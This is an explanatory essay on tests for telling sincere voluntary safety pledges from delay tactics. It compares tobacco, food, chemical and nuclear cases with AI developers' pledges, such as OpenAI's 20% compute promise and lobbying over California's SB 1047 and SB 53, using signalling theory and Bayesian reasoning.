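# Tests for telling good-faith safety commitments from delay tactics

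## Good faith, delay and the pledges to be compared

A voluntary safety commitment is a public promise a company makes about a hazard when no law requires it to. The company may promise to study the hazard, limit it, let outsiders examine it, or halt a product if the evidence turns against it. Such promises are one part of self-regulation, in which an industry or company writes its own safety rules and usually polices them. Cigarette makers, chemical producers and nuclear power station operators all made such commitments in the twentieth century. Frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, have made a series of them since 2023.

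Legislators, regulators and the public have to decide how far to rely on such a promise long before anyone knows its outcome. If they rely on an empty one, they may shelve a law and leave people exposed for years. If they dismiss a serious one, they lose whatever the company would have done, and perhaps the help of the people who know the hazard best.

A sincere firm is one that acts in good faith, meaning it intends to do what it promised even when that becomes expensive. A delaying firm makes the promise mainly to postpone regulation, lawsuits or a loss of sales. The first definition mentions expense because almost any firm will keep a promise that costs it nothing. The second includes "mainly" because nearly every company that regulates itself is thinking partly about legislation, and it can be glad that a law is postponed and still mean what it promised.

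A firm can delay without lying by wording its promise so carefully that it can keep it to the letter and change very little. In the United States, food companies in the Children's Food and Beverage Advertising Initiative pledged not to advertise certain brands in media aimed at children. In 2016 more than half of the television advertisements that children saw from these companies were for those brands, according to the Global Food Research Program's *Industry Self-regulation* (2020), a critical factsheet subtitled "Empty pledges". The advertisements ran outside children's programmes, so the companies could claim that they had complied.

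### Intention, conduct and result

A firm's intentions, its actions and their results are separate facts, but people tend to infer one from another, taking a good result as proof of good faith or a bad one as proof of deceit. Mismatches between the three are easy to find in the food and drink industry, because companies there have made many health pledges and researchers have followed up many of them.

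The National Salt Reduction Initiative is a plausible case of a sincere promise that failed. New York City's health department introduced it in 2009, and five restaurant chains and 23 packaged-food companies committed to meet a sodium target in at least one category of food. The programme aimed to cut sodium by 25% over five years. By 2014 the average sodium density of what people bought had fallen by an estimated 6.8%, and only 2 of 61 food categories had reached their targets. Circumstances suggest that the companies were sincere, but don't prove it. The scheme came from a health department rather than a trade association, and the companies accepted numbers against which anyone could measure them. A firm that planned to do nothing would more likely have asked for something vaguer. Some of the companies may even have kept their word, since each had to meet a target in only one category.

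The most likely example of an insincere promise that did some good is a set of guidelines on drinks in schools. The American Beverage Association, the trade body of the US soft drink industry, released them in 2006 with the Alliance for a Healthier Generation, a partnership of two health-minded charities. *The politics of voluntary self-regulation* (Lacy-Nichols, Scrinis and Carey, 2019) recounts an earlier case study of the negotiations, which drew on accounts from the public health advocates who took part. According to that study, the industry launched the guidelines to pre-empt stronger measures already under discussion, and the final terms were far weaker than those discussed earlier. The advocates were one party to a dispute, so their accounts are not neutral.

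Even so, the association reported, from the industry's own counts, that the beverage calories shipped to schools had fallen by 58% after two years, and in 2017 it put the fall at 90%. Advocacy groups objected that nobody had set benchmarks beforehand or independently evaluated the guidelines, and that the guidelines did not cover sports drinks, energy drinks or diet sodas. If the true fall was even a third of the claimed one, schoolchildren gained something compared with having no rule at all. The calorie counts don't show whether they gained compared with the rules that the guidelines displaced.

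A firm's results can also make its pledge look more effective than it was. Sixteen food manufacturers pledged to sell a trillion fewer calories in the United States by 2012, and by that year they had sold 6.4 trillion fewer than in 2007. The drop was smaller than expected from the trend before the pledge, and the factsheet attributes much of it to shoppers who moved to private-label brands after the recession. The figure is therefore almost no evidence of what the companies did, let alone what they intended.

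It is just as easy to make the opposite error and blame pledges for harm they did not cause. A 2019 comparison of 22 countries found more television advertising of unhealthy food at children's peak viewing times in countries with industry self-regulation (3.8 advertisements an hour) than in countries with no policy (2.6). Pledges may not have caused the difference, because companies have most reason to offer them where advertising is already heavy enough to provoke complaint.

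Intention is the hardest of these facts to establish, partly because people in the same company can have different motives. A scientist hired to study a hazard may believe in the project and work honestly on it, while the executives who approved the budget may value it because it gives their lawyers and lobbyists something to point to. In that case, the scientist would sincerely vouch for the company's good faith and be mistaken. Managers also leave, and a new chief executive may find a predecessor's sincere promise inconvenient.

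Researchers know a good deal about tobacco companies' motives because litigation made the companies' internal documents public. Lacy-Nichols and colleagues point out that scholars of the food industry have no such archive and have mostly inferred similar motives from similar behaviour. Their study instead used 165 public documents that the Australian Beverages Council, another soft drink trade body, produced between 1998 and 2016. As governments began to consider action on obesity, the council worried that governments and consumer groups would "set standards without industry input". In 2006 it published a formal *Commitment* on obesity, one week before an international obesity congress opened in Sydney, to "minimize negative publicity during the congress". Afterwards it paid for research on falling consumption of sugary drinks and told governments that further regulation was unnecessary.

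This is unusually direct evidence of why a trade body made a pledge when it did. It leaves open whether the member companies meant to carry out the terms, since a sincere industry would also choose a favorable time to announce them. Even frank documents may therefore not be enough to tell whether a pledge was made in good faith.

A company's conduct is easier to observe than its motives, and sometimes it is revealing at the time. In the early 1990s the Tobacco Institute of India, the country's cigarette trade body, promoted a voluntary advertising code before the Health Ministry introduced its bill in December 1994. *Tobacco industry thwarts ad ban legislation in India in the 1990s* traces the code to a manager at British American Tobacco in London and to advice from two other multinationals, which outsiders could hardly have known. But the institute had also said that it wanted to work with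 the Advertising Standards Council of India, and then rejected the council's proposed code, partly because it banned celebrity testimonials. The council could draw a conclusion from that refusal without seeing private letters, and other outsiders who cannot read a company's files also have to judge it by what it does.

### Why firms regulate themselves

Delay is only one of several reasons for a company to bind itself. *Healthy people and healthy profits?*, a study of how to govern the commercial causes of chronic disease, notes that a pledge can raise sales or prevent a boycott by answering customers' worries, and can distinguish a firm from rivals that do not take part. In *Green Firms Bearing Gifts*, the economist Thomas Lyon adds that pollution may be a symptom of inefficient production, in which case reducing it also saves money. Voluntary action can suit governments too, because it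 costs them little and may secure better compliance than a poorly enforced law.

Companies sometimes state the defensive motive openly. The brewer AB InBev said on its website that "by adhering fully" to its voluntary code "we protect our business". *The illusion of righteousness*, a study of the alcohol industry, takes this as evidence of pre-emptive defence. It is, but protecting the business also gives the company a reason to keep to the code.

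The economic theory of pre-emption starts from this mixture of motives. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) treats a campaign for regulation as a kind of market entry. Consumers who want a law must spend time and money to organise and lobby, and they will do so only if the law would benefit them enough to justify it. A firm can therefore deter them with voluntary restraints, much as an established company keeps out a rival by making entry unprofitable. The firm overinvests in restraint, which leaves the public better off and a campaign with less to win.

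A simple example with invented figures shows how this works. Let *G* be the value to consumers of a strict law, *V* the value of what firms do voluntarily, and *C* the cost of a campaign for the law. Consumers campaign only if *G* − *V* is greater than *C*. Suppose the law is worth 100 and the campaign costs 40. If firms do nothing voluntarily, consumers campaign and end up 60 better off. If firms adopt measures worth 61, the law would add only 39, which is less than the cost of the campaign, so consumers don't campaign. The firms avoid a law worth 100 to consumers by adopting measures worth 61, and consumers gain slightly more than the 60 they would have gained by campaigning and winning.

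So a firm that acts voluntarily to forestall a law is not acting in bad faith for that reason alone, and the public may even benefit. Maxwell and colleagues also found the effect in data on toxic chemical releases. Firms cut their releases as the threat of regulation, measured by membership of conservation groups, grew. That measure is indirect, but the result suggests that political pressure changed firms' actual releases as well as their publicity.

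The argument depends on two conditions that safety promises often fail to meet. The first is that the public can tell what the voluntary measures are worth. If consumers believe the measures are worth 61 when they are really worth 10, they won't campaign, and will end up 50 worse off than if they had. The second is that the firm has already acted. Cleaner equipment stays in place after the campaigners leave, whereas a promise about future conduct relieves the same pressure before the firm has spent anything, and the promise can lapse. In Spain, compliance with the industry's pledges on advertising food to children fell from 51% in 2008 to 12% in 2012.

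There is some evidence that small voluntary measures are enough to reduce demand for a law. Political Science Now's *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* summarises experiments in which relatively modest voluntary environmental programmes dissuaded voters, activists and government officials from seeking stricter government regulation. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry had joined. Because such experiments measure only demand for legislation, they cannot show how many actual bills failed as a result.

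The United Kingdom's Public Health Responsibility Deal, a partnership between government and business that began in 2011, shows how drafting can weaken a pledge. Companies helped to devise the pledges and often signed up to things they were already doing. On trans fats, a company could either promise to remove them or declare that it did not use them, and very few chose to start removing them. Revisions to the calorie pledge took out both the baseline and the measurable indicators, so nobody could later tell whether a company had kept it. Participants told interviewers that reputation and avoiding regulation were two key motives. In the model's terms, the public also gave up a policy that worked for measures of unknown value, because the Deal replaced a salt-reduction strategy that the independent Food Standards Agency had run for a decade. The Global Food Research Program describes the consequences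 for health as negative.

### Two earlier checklists

Others have tried to define a trustworthy pledge in advance. In *The food industry and self-regulation*, Sharma, Teret and Brownell (2010) compared the food industry's pledges with self-regulation in other industries, which they judged an abject failure in tobacco and more successful in forestry and marine fisheries. They used the comparison to define eight standards that self-regulation should meet to be effective. The standards centre on transparency, meaningful benchmarks, objective evaluation and oversight, and they call for rules based in science. The school drinks guidelines show why these matter, because without benchmarks or an outside evaluator, the only support for the 58% and 90% figures is the trade body's own account.

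PepsiCo endorsed several of these ideas in *The role and challenges of the food industry in addressing chronic disease*, including standards that draw on scientific bodies such as the World Health Organization. Such general agreement commits a company to very little. Two years after the standards appeared, Brownell, one of their three proposers, called the belief in working with the food industry a trap and told public health advocates to work for regulation instead (*Thinking Forward*, 2012). He offered this as a judgement from thirty years in the field. It is a fair warning that a list of standards can itself become a reason to delay.

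The other checklist concerns cigarette companies that say they are changing into something else. Philip Morris International, for example, has spoken since 2016 of a "smoke-free future". Edwards, Hoek and colleagues, in *Evaluating tobacco industry ‘transformation’*, define a transforming company as one that makes substantial, rapid and verifiable progress towards ending the production and sale of conventional tobacco products within five years, in every market where it operates. They set out three essential criteria:

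- The company makes substantial progress towards eliminating conventional products, under a plan with steps that are hard to reverse, such as closing factories and giving up trademarks, and with independent monitors who have full access to its internal data.
- It does not obstruct tobacco control measures in any jurisdiction.
- It acts to reduce the uptake of smoking and to end the disparities that concentrate smoking among poorer and marginalised groups.

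Replacing cigarettes with acceptable alternatives is a secondary criterion, and it counts only if the company also meets the three essential ones. Edwards and colleagues found no company that met those three. They call what they saw "pseudo-transformation", in which a company does the minimum to reduce cigarette sales, gains legitimacy from claiming to be changing, and uses that legitimacy to argue that stricter policies are unnecessary.

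Part of their evidence comes from comparing what the company promises with what was going to happen anyway, a test that works for almost any pledge. Philip Morris International had published "aspirational" yearly cuts in its cigarette shipments. At that pace, shipments would reach zero in 2043, one year later than if the decline of 2012 to 2019 had continued. The company also pledged to stop selling cigarettes in the United Kingdom, where it held less than 10% of the market. A foundation that it funds had launched an index of "transformation" whose sales score gave 90% of the weight to the ratio between old and new products, so a company could rise in the index by selling more e-cigarettes without selling fewer cigarettes.

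Edwards and colleagues, two of whom had support from a Bloomberg Philanthropies programme called Stopping Tobacco Organizations and Products, concede that their five-year deadline is open to dispute. A company with an honest ten-year plan would fail their definition, so failure alone does not prove an intention to delay. Their criterion on obstruction is stronger. They reason that tobacco control laws bind all companies equally, so a firm that wanted to leave the cigarette business would not lose out to rivals by supporting them. When New Zealand consulted on a plan to end smoking, three large tobacco companies opposed all of its major proposals. A company can object to a particular law in good faith, perhaps because it is badly drafted, but that defence is less convincing when the company opposes every measure that would bring about its own stated goal.

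Six tests take up what these lists have in common and apply to hazards well beyond food and tobacco. They ask whether the company has:

- sent a costly signal, meaning an action that would cost a delaying firm more than it would gain by being believed, and that a sincere firm can afford;
- left the researchers who study the hazard independent of its interests;
- left them free to publish adverse results, the findings that harm the firm that paid for or hosted the work;
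- named in advance a stopping condition, a finding or event on which it will halt;
- accepted external verification, in which outsiders check whether it did what it says it did;
- agreed to sanctions if it breaks its word.

Several of these tests have clear precedents. Requiring steps that are hard to reverse is a demand for costly signals, and both checklists require outside evaluation. Benchmarks are similar to stopping conditions, but a benchmark only shows how far a company has got, while a stopping condition obliges it to give something up. Edwards and colleagues come close to a stopping condition when they say that a transforming company would withdraw a new product on evidence that young people or non-smokers were taking it up. Their criteria provide for monitors but set no penalty for a bad report, which the test of sanctions adds. The tests on research matter most where the hazard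 is still in dispute, which is no longer the case with cigarettes.

The six tests cover obstruction of laws under costly signals rather than in a separate test, because a company that backs a binding law gives up the delay that a stalling firm wants. They leave out results, such as how many people still smoke, because they are meant to help people judge a pledge before the results are in.

The pledges that follow come from four industries, in order of date.

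| Industry | Date | Hazard | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tobacco (US cigarette makers) | 1954 | Illness from smoking | Fund research on smoking and health, and cooperate with public health authorities |
| Chemicals (DuPont) | 1974–75 | Damage to the ozone layer from chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) | Stop production if credible science showed a threat to health |
| Nuclear power (Institute of Nuclear Power Operations) | 1979 | Reactor accidents | Hold plants to common standards and let the industry's own institute inspect them |
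| Chemicals (Responsible Care) | 1985 in Canada, 1988 in the US | Accidents and pollution at chemical plants | Follow the industry's codes of safe practice |
| AI (developers' pledges at the White House) | July 2023 | Misuse and other risks of powerful models | Test models before release, partly through outside experts, and share information on risks |
| AI (Anthropic) | September 2023 | Catastrophic harm from advanced AI models | Pause development if safeguards fell behind the models' capabilities |

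## Costly signals and promises that cost nothing

Every company in that table made its promise by issuing a statement. Statements cost almost nothing to issue, so a sincere firm and a delaying firm could publish the same words. Game theorists, who study choices whose results depend on what other people choose, have worked since the 1950s on the general question of what one party can learn from another that has a motive to mislead it.

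### When words alone are informative

For the purpose of judging pledges, cheap talk is a statement that costs a firm nothing and that sincere and delaying firms would both make. Game theorists use the term more broadly, for any message that is free to send, and such messages can still be informative. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a sender with private information and a receiver whose action affects them both. In equilibrium, when neither side could gain by behaving differently, the sender reports only a range in which the truth lies.

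Suppose a firm knows how severe a hazard is on a scale from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. A regulator wants a rule exactly as strict as the hazard is severe, and the firm wants one that is softer by 0.1. Exact reports cannot work, because the firm would understate every figure and the regulator would learn to correct for it. But the firm can credibly say "mild" for any hazard below 0.7 and "severe" for any above it, with the regulator responding with the middle of the range, 0.35 or 0.85. At a severity of exactly 0.7, the firm would like a rule of 0.6, which is equally far from both responses, so it gains nothing by misreporting. Once the firm wants a rule softer by 0.25 or more, even this two-word code fails and the regulator should ignore the firm's reports.

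Words are informative to the extent that the sender's and receiver's interests overlap. According to the lecture notes in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Cheap Talk*, a sender and receiver who want the same thing can communicate fully, while those with directly opposed interests cannot communicate at all.

Intentions are harder to communicate than hazards. Sincere and delaying firms both want the public to believe in their good faith, and the delaying firm may want it more urgently. A delaying firm would make any statement that a sincere firm would make, so hearing "safety is our first priority" should not change a listener's opinion of the firm.

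In *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, the economist Navin Kartik places pure cheap talk at one end of a continuum. At the other end is verifiable disclosure, where a sender may keep silent but cannot lie. Most corporate promises fall in between, because a company that breaks its word may lose staff, customers or a lawsuit. How much the public can learn from a promise therefore depends on how much the company would lose by breaking it.

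### The separating condition

The economist Michael Spence showed in 1973 how an action that takes effort can convey information that words alone cannot. His example was education. Employers cannot see how able an applicant is, but if able people find a degree easier to earn, a degree can identify them even if the course taught them nothing useful. The degree has to be hard enough that less able people don't think the job is worth the effort, and easy enough that able people do.

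The same reasoning applies to a firm that wants the public to trust it. If *B* is the value of being believed, and *c* is the cost of the signal to each kind of firm, a signal separates sincere firms from delaying ones when:

*c*(sincere) < *B* < *c*(delaying)

Suppose being believed is worth 100 to either firm, because it keeps customers and staves off a law. A firm can earn that belief by signing a binding rule to stop selling a product if researchers find a specified level of harm. Signing costs the sincere firm 40 and the delaying firm 150. The sincere firm signs because it gains 60, while the delaying firm would lose 50 and so does not sign.

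The same rule costs the delaying firm much more than the sincere one only because the delaying firm would otherwise keep selling after the harm was found. Both firms pay 40 for audits, paperwork and the occasional false alarm. The sincere firm would stop selling anyway if the harm turned out to be real, so the rule costs it nothing more. If there is an even chance that researchers find the harm, and stopping would forfeit profits of 220, the rule costs the delaying firm another 110 on average.

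Small changes can stop the rule from separating the sincere firm from the delaying one. Suppose an escape clause lets a firm set its promise aside in stated circumstances, and the delaying firm could use it half the time. That firm's expected loss from stopping falls from 110 to 55, and the whole rule now costs it 95. It gains 5 by signing, so it signs and looks the same as the sincere firm. Raising the value of being believed has a similar effect. If a severe bill is close to passing and being believed is worth 160, the delaying firm signs even the strict rule. A pledge made under an imminent threat of legislation is therefore weaker evidence of good faith than the same pledge made without that threat.

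A signal can also cost too much. A small sincere firm that would have to spend 120 on the audits will refuse a rule that a larger firm accepts, so its refusal is better evidence of its size than of its intentions. A large medical research budget is also poor evidence of sincerity by itself. If being believed is worth 100 to a firm and it can earn that belief by giving 90 to medical research, it gains 10 whether or not it is sincere.

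### Paying now or paying on breach

After 1945, the United States promised to defend distant allies and needed others to believe it would go to war for them, as Reiter (2025) recounts in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*. The economist Thomas Schelling proposed that a state could make such a commitment credible by tying its own hands, so that it could no longer easily back down. A company can do the same by signing a contract it cannot cancel or by giving an outsider the power to stop a project.

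*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) distinguishes two kinds of costly signal. A leader can sink costs by doing something expensive at the outset, such as mobilising troops, and that money is gone whatever happens next. Or the leader can tie hands by making a public threat, so that voters at home will punish a retreat. In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal, and on average they do better by tying their hands, although this makes war more likely.

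A company could give 50 million dollars to a university, or it could deposit 50 million with a trustee who keeps the money if the company breaks its promise. The gift costs a sincere firm as much as a stalling one. With the deposit, a sincere firm loses little more than the use of the money for a while, but a stalling firm loses the whole sum if it breaks its promise as planned. Penalties for breaking a promise therefore distinguish sincere firms from stalling ones more efficiently. They also carry a danger comparable to the extra risk of war that Fearon described, because a firm that has tied its hands may have to withdraw a harmless product after a false alarm.

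Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, credits Fearon with distinguishing commitment from signalling, which scholars had often confused. A signal reveals what a firm already intends, while a commitment changes what it will later find worth doing. If the deposit is large enough, even a firm that intends to delay will keep its promise once it has signed. Legislators who can get a commitment that strong have less need to know the firm's motives.

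Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* added two kinds of cost to Fearon's pair. The signaller incurs instalment costs in the future, and incurs reducible costs immediately but can recover them over time. *Decoding Intentions* (2023), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), applied all four to AI.

| Kind of cost | When the firm pays | CSET's examples in AI |
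|---|---|---|
| Tied hands | If it goes back on its word | Public commitments to test and evaluate models |
| Sunk costs | At the outset, whatever it does later | Large investments in testing facilities |
| Instalment costs | Later, for as long as the arrangement lasts | Sustained verification of AI systems, tools to account for chips in data centres |
| Reducible costs | At the outset, with a chance to recover them | Investment in models whose workings people can interpret |

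Quek also ran experiments and found that each kind of cost can make a signal more credible when the cost is high, and that reducible costs can do so even when they are low. The experiments measured what observers believed, which may be more than the signals justified. An observer who gives a firm full credit for an outlay it expects to recover is relying on weak evidence.

The first row of the table is the disputable one. CSET defines a costly signal as one for which the sender pays a political, reputational or monetary price if they back down, so a public pledge qualifies. But a reputation suffers only if people notice the breach, agree that it is one, and care. *Decoding Intentions* acknowledges part of this problem when it warns that companies may see the costs of a signal differently from governments. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023), a paper on how AI companies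 might show good intent, makes the related point, in discussing what it calls "community uptake," that a signal works only when its audience shares an understanding of what it means.

One of CSET's case studies concerns Anthropic, a frontier AI developer that held back its chatbot, Claude, until another company had released a similarly capable product. The report treats the delay as an instalment cost that showed Anthropic was willing to avoid the corner-cutting that followed the release of ChatGPT. Helen Toner, one of the report's co-authors, was then on the board of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Holding back a product costs money, but it costs a firm that is stalling on safety no more than a sincere one, and a young company may have other reasons to launch late. The stronger argument that Anthropic was sincere is that the public didn't yet know about Claude, so holding it back earned the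 company no trust at the time.

A commitment that a firm must keep up over time is evidence of good faith only while the firm keeps it up. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a page on the Effective Altruism Forum, summarises a critic's complaint that Anthropic's leaders gave early investors and staff the impression that the company would not push the frontier of AI capabilities. Anthropic later released models, including Claude 3 Opus, that it described as at the frontier. If the critic is right about those early assurances, the delay was good evidence of what the company intended in 2022 but poor evidence of what it would do in 2024.

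### How much a signal should change the estimate

Real firms differ in size, wealth and willingness to take risks, so no signal perfectly separates sincere firms from delaying ones. Some delaying firms will accept a demanding safeguard because they misjudge its cost, and some sincere firms will refuse it. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence, shows how much an imperfect signal should change an opinion.

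Suppose 30 of 100 firms are sincere, so an observer who knows nothing else gives each a 30% chance of being sincere. Suppose also that 60% of sincere firms and 10% of delaying firms would accept a given safeguard. Then 18 sincere firms and 7 delaying firms accept it, so 72% of those that accept are sincere. Of the 75 that refuse, 12 are sincere, or 16%.

By Bayes' rule, a firm's acceptance multiplies the odds that it is sincere by the ratio of the two acceptance rates. Sincere firms are six times as likely to accept, so the odds rise from 3:7 to 18:7. If 95% of both kinds of firm would make a statement, the ratio is one, so the statement is cheap talk and leaves the odds unchanged.

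These numbers are invented, and nobody has counted how many delaying firms accept any real safeguard. If 30% of them would accept, acceptance raises the chance of sincerity from 30% only to 46%. People who agree about the evidence can also disagree about the firm because they started with different estimates. With the original numbers, someone who began with a 10% chance of sincerity should end at 40% after seeing the firm accept, and someone who began at 60% should end at 90%.

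A second test helps only if it adds information that the first did not. Consider a second safeguard with the same acceptance rates as the first. If accepting one makes a firm no more or less likely to accept the other, among both sincere and insincere firms, then passing both tests multiplies the odds of sincerity by six twice, and the chance of sincerity rises to 94%. If exactly the same firms accept both, the chance stays at 72%, because the first acceptance already made the second certain.

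Most cases fall between those two. Say that among the firms that accepted the first safeguard, 90% of the sincere ones and 60% of the delaying ones accept the second. About 16 of the 18 sincere firms and 4 of the 7 delaying firms remain. The chance that a remaining firm is sincere rises to 79%, well short of 94%. This happens when something other than sincerity helps a firm pass both tests. A rich company with a large policy department can publish a safety plan, endow a research centre and invite outside experts to a conference, all because it has the money and staff. Anyone who counts these as three separate pieces of evidence will be far too confident. A second test is more useful if a delaying firm with those resources would probably fail it.

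### OpenAI's promise of computing power

On 5 July 2023 OpenAI announced Superalignment, a team that would look for ways to control AI systems much more intelligent than people. Alignment is the work of making such systems do what people intend. Computing power, or "compute", is among an AI developer's scarcest resources, because training and running large models takes enormous numbers of specialised chips. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI said it was "dedicating 20% of the compute we’ve secured to date" to the effort over the next four years. Jan Leike, who led the team with OpenAI's co-founder Ilya Sutskever, said this was "not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023).

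Handing over the chips would have been a costly signal, because a company that cared only about its products would be unlikely to give up a fifth of its chips. But the announcement itself transferred nothing, and its wording left much unspecified.

The 20% applied to computing power that OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If its total tripled, the promised amount would shrink to under 7% of the whole. OpenAI also gave no schedule. If the promise came to 20,000 units over four years, the company could supply 5,000 a year, or 1,000 a year for three years and 17,000 in the last. It also didn't say clearly who would get the computing power. The announcement's opening paragraph linked it to the new team. Further down, OpenAI called the team its "chief basic research bet" but said it expected many teams to contribute.

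Ten months later, in May 2024, Sutskever and Leike both resigned, and OpenAI disbanded the team and moved its remaining members, about 25 people, to other work. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reported for *Fortune* that six people familiar with the team said it never received anything close to 20%. Its regular computing budget, which OpenAI reviewed every quarter, was far smaller, and managers routinely refused its requests for extra chips between reviews. One source said nobody had ever told the team how to calculate the 20%.

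Kahn's sources were anonymous and some may have been aggrieved, but Leike publicly supported part of their account. He wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and at times "struggling for compute". Five sources said the trouble worsened after November 2023, when Sutskever joined the board's failed attempt to remove the chief executive, Sam Altman, and lost his influence within the company, while another said the shortage had been there from the start. If the five are right, the pledge may have been sincere in July but dependent on one executive's standing, which outsiders could not observe.

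OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment. Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, thanked Leike publicly and wrote that safety work had to keep pace with each new model. In July 2024 five US senators asked in their *Letter to OpenAI* what steps the company was taking to meet the promise and, if it was not meeting it, what share of its computing power went to safety research. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that the company would keep its promise to devote 20% to safety research over several years, as BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says dedicated to safety in letter to US lawmakers* (2024) reported. He added that the promise had always covered safety work across the company, but he gave no figure for what it had spent. The next day Altman repeated the promise in a post quoted in NDTV's *OpenAI says dedicated to safety in letter to US lawmakers*.

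| Date | Share of what | Purpose | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023, announcement | 20% of the computing power secured by then | Alignment of superintelligent AI | Four years |
| July 2024, Kwon's letter | At least 20% of the computing power the company "had secured" | AI safety across the company | "Multi-year" |
| August 2024, Altman's post | At least 20% of "the computing resources" | Safety efforts across the company | None given |

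The promise's purpose widened and its deadline disappeared. OpenAI can fairly point out that the original text mentioned many teams, but the same announcement described the new team's work as additional to its existing efforts on the safety of current products such as ChatGPT. If routine safety work counts towards the 20%, OpenAI could keep the promise without doing anything new. Altman's version was also easy to mistake for a share of all the company's computing resources, and The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models* reported it as a pledge of at least 20% of them.

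On the most lenient reading, OpenAI still has time to keep its promise, because the four years run until July 2027. The evidence that it departed from the plain meaning of the announcement is much stronger than the evidence that it broke the promise outright. A company that meant to supply the chips later would have had little reason to dissolve the team that was to use them. The refusals are also more likely if the company had given up on the pledge than if it was postponing it, though a severe chip shortage would explain some of them.

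Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* that OpenAI, which had paused some of its training that summer, estimated that new safety monitoring would add about 20% to its computing costs. This is a running cost of watching models at work, and it is separate from the 20% pledged in 2023. It may be a better signal than the pledge if the company bears it, but it does not show that anyone received the 2023 allocation.

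A resource pledge is far easier to check when it has a time frame. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, committed $25 billion to good causes in October 2025 without setting one. In March 2026 it promised to grant $1 billion over the following year, as WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026) reported. The second sum is much smaller, but anyone will be able to tell in 2027 whether the foundation paid it.

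### Lobbying as a signal

Outsiders can test a firm's promise without seeing inside the company by checking whether it supports a law that would make the promise binding. The law would bind rivals too, so a sincere firm has little reason to oppose it, just as a cigarette company that truly wanted to end smoking would have little reason to oppose a law restricting the whole industry. In the earlier example, the law would cost the delaying firm 150 and leave the sincere firm roughly where it was.

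The test requires a particular bill, because almost any company can support "sensible regulation" without committing to any text. A company risks little by supporting a bill that is sure to fail or is weaker than its existing promises. Large firms may also welcome rules that smaller competitors cannot afford, so support does not prove good faith. Opposition does not prove bad faith either. Suppose a firm has a 30% chance of being sincere, and half of sincere firms and 85% of delaying ones would oppose a given bill. The firm's opposition then lowers that chance only to 20%.

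SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, would have required developers of the largest models to adopt safety plans and let the state sue them over serious failures. Three weeks after his letter to the senators, Kwon wrote to oppose the bill for OpenAI, arguing that the federal government should regulate frontier AI and that a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation. Anthropic asked for changes, including the removal of some state powers to act before harm occurred. After legislators amended the bill, Anthropic told Governor Gavin Newsom that its benefits probably outweighed its costs, but Newsom vetoed it.

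A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum accuses Anthropic of lobbying against strong regulation, and the company's amendments did weaken the bill. Anthropic argued that the law should deter harm by holding companies responsible for it, without prescribing their methods while the science was immature. Its later conduct supports that defence to some extent, because a firm that wanted only to stop the bill could have accepted the concessions and kept opposing it.

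In ChinaTalk's *Helen Toner Takes the Reins at CSET*, Toner described how California went from an "awful" debate over SB 1047 to a governor's panel, a report and a less controversial bill. Newsom signed that bill, SB 53, in September 2025. It requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and allows fines if they fail to follow them, which comes close to turning a voluntary promise into a legal duty. Anthropic sent a clearer signal than OpenAI by endorsing the bill before it passed. OpenAI asked California to treat a developer as compliant if it had signed the European Union's code of practice or a safety agreement with a US federal agency, arguing that overlapping rules waste effort. But the federal agreements were voluntary, so the proposal would have let developers meet a binding requirement through a voluntary commitment.

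Political spending can be more informative than position papers, because it costs money and has a definite aim. In August 2025 investors and technology executives launched a $100 million super PAC, a US political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections, to support candidates favourable to the AI industry (AI Safety Newsletter, *Big Tech Launches $100 Million pro-AI Super PAC*). Its backers included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Brockman. The committee says it wants one national framework in place of conflicting state laws. Brockman donated in his own name, and his donations do not prove OpenAI's policy, but he is one of the people who would decide whether OpenAI keeps its promises.

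In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports AI safeguards. It would be odd for a company trying to delay regulation to help elect people who want to regulate it. But the donation could also be self-interested. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, had accused Anthropic of seeking "regulatory capture", meaning rules that suit the company itself. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that SB 53 exempted companies with annual revenue below $500 million. The exemption answers the charge that the law burdened start-ups, but Anthropic could still gain from rules that burden its large rivals more.

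An industry's public support for safety can also differ from what it lobbies for. On 2 June 2026 an executive order asked AI companies to submit models voluntarily for safety testing 30 days before release. Lobbying had reportedly cut the period from 90 days, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). The next day OpenAI published a *public policy agenda* (2026) with a section on the safety, security and accountability of frontier models. The timing does not show that OpenAI lobbied for the change. A sincere developer might also object to a 90-day wait because competitors release new models every few months. It could show good faith by proposing and lobbying for a shorter binding period with penalties.

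## Independence of the researchers

Giving up control of research is better evidence of good faith than spending a lot on it, because a firm that wants to postpone bad news has a strong reason to keep some say over who does the research. A firm that wants to know the answer loses little by giving that up.

Researchers are independent of a company to the extent that the company does not control their work. Four questions cover most of the ways it can do so:

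- Who pays for the work?
- Who chooses the researchers?
- Who chooses the questions they study?
- Who can end the work?

Funding alone doesn't show how much control a company has over research, though it is usually the easiest thing to find out and people often check nothing else. A company can have a great deal of control over research it doesn't pay for if it owns what is being studied and decides who may examine it, and it has little control over the research that follows when it gives a university money without conditions.

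Researchers can also be competent and honest without being independent. Suppose 85 of 100 qualified experts think a product causes cancer and 15 doubt it. Ten chosen at random would probably include eight or nine who think the product harmful, but a company that makes its own selection can hire ten doubters, all competent and all saying what they believe. A company can have the same effect by choosing the questions researchers study. A scientist who spends a career on the genetics of cancer may publish nothing false and never test whether cigarettes cause the disease.

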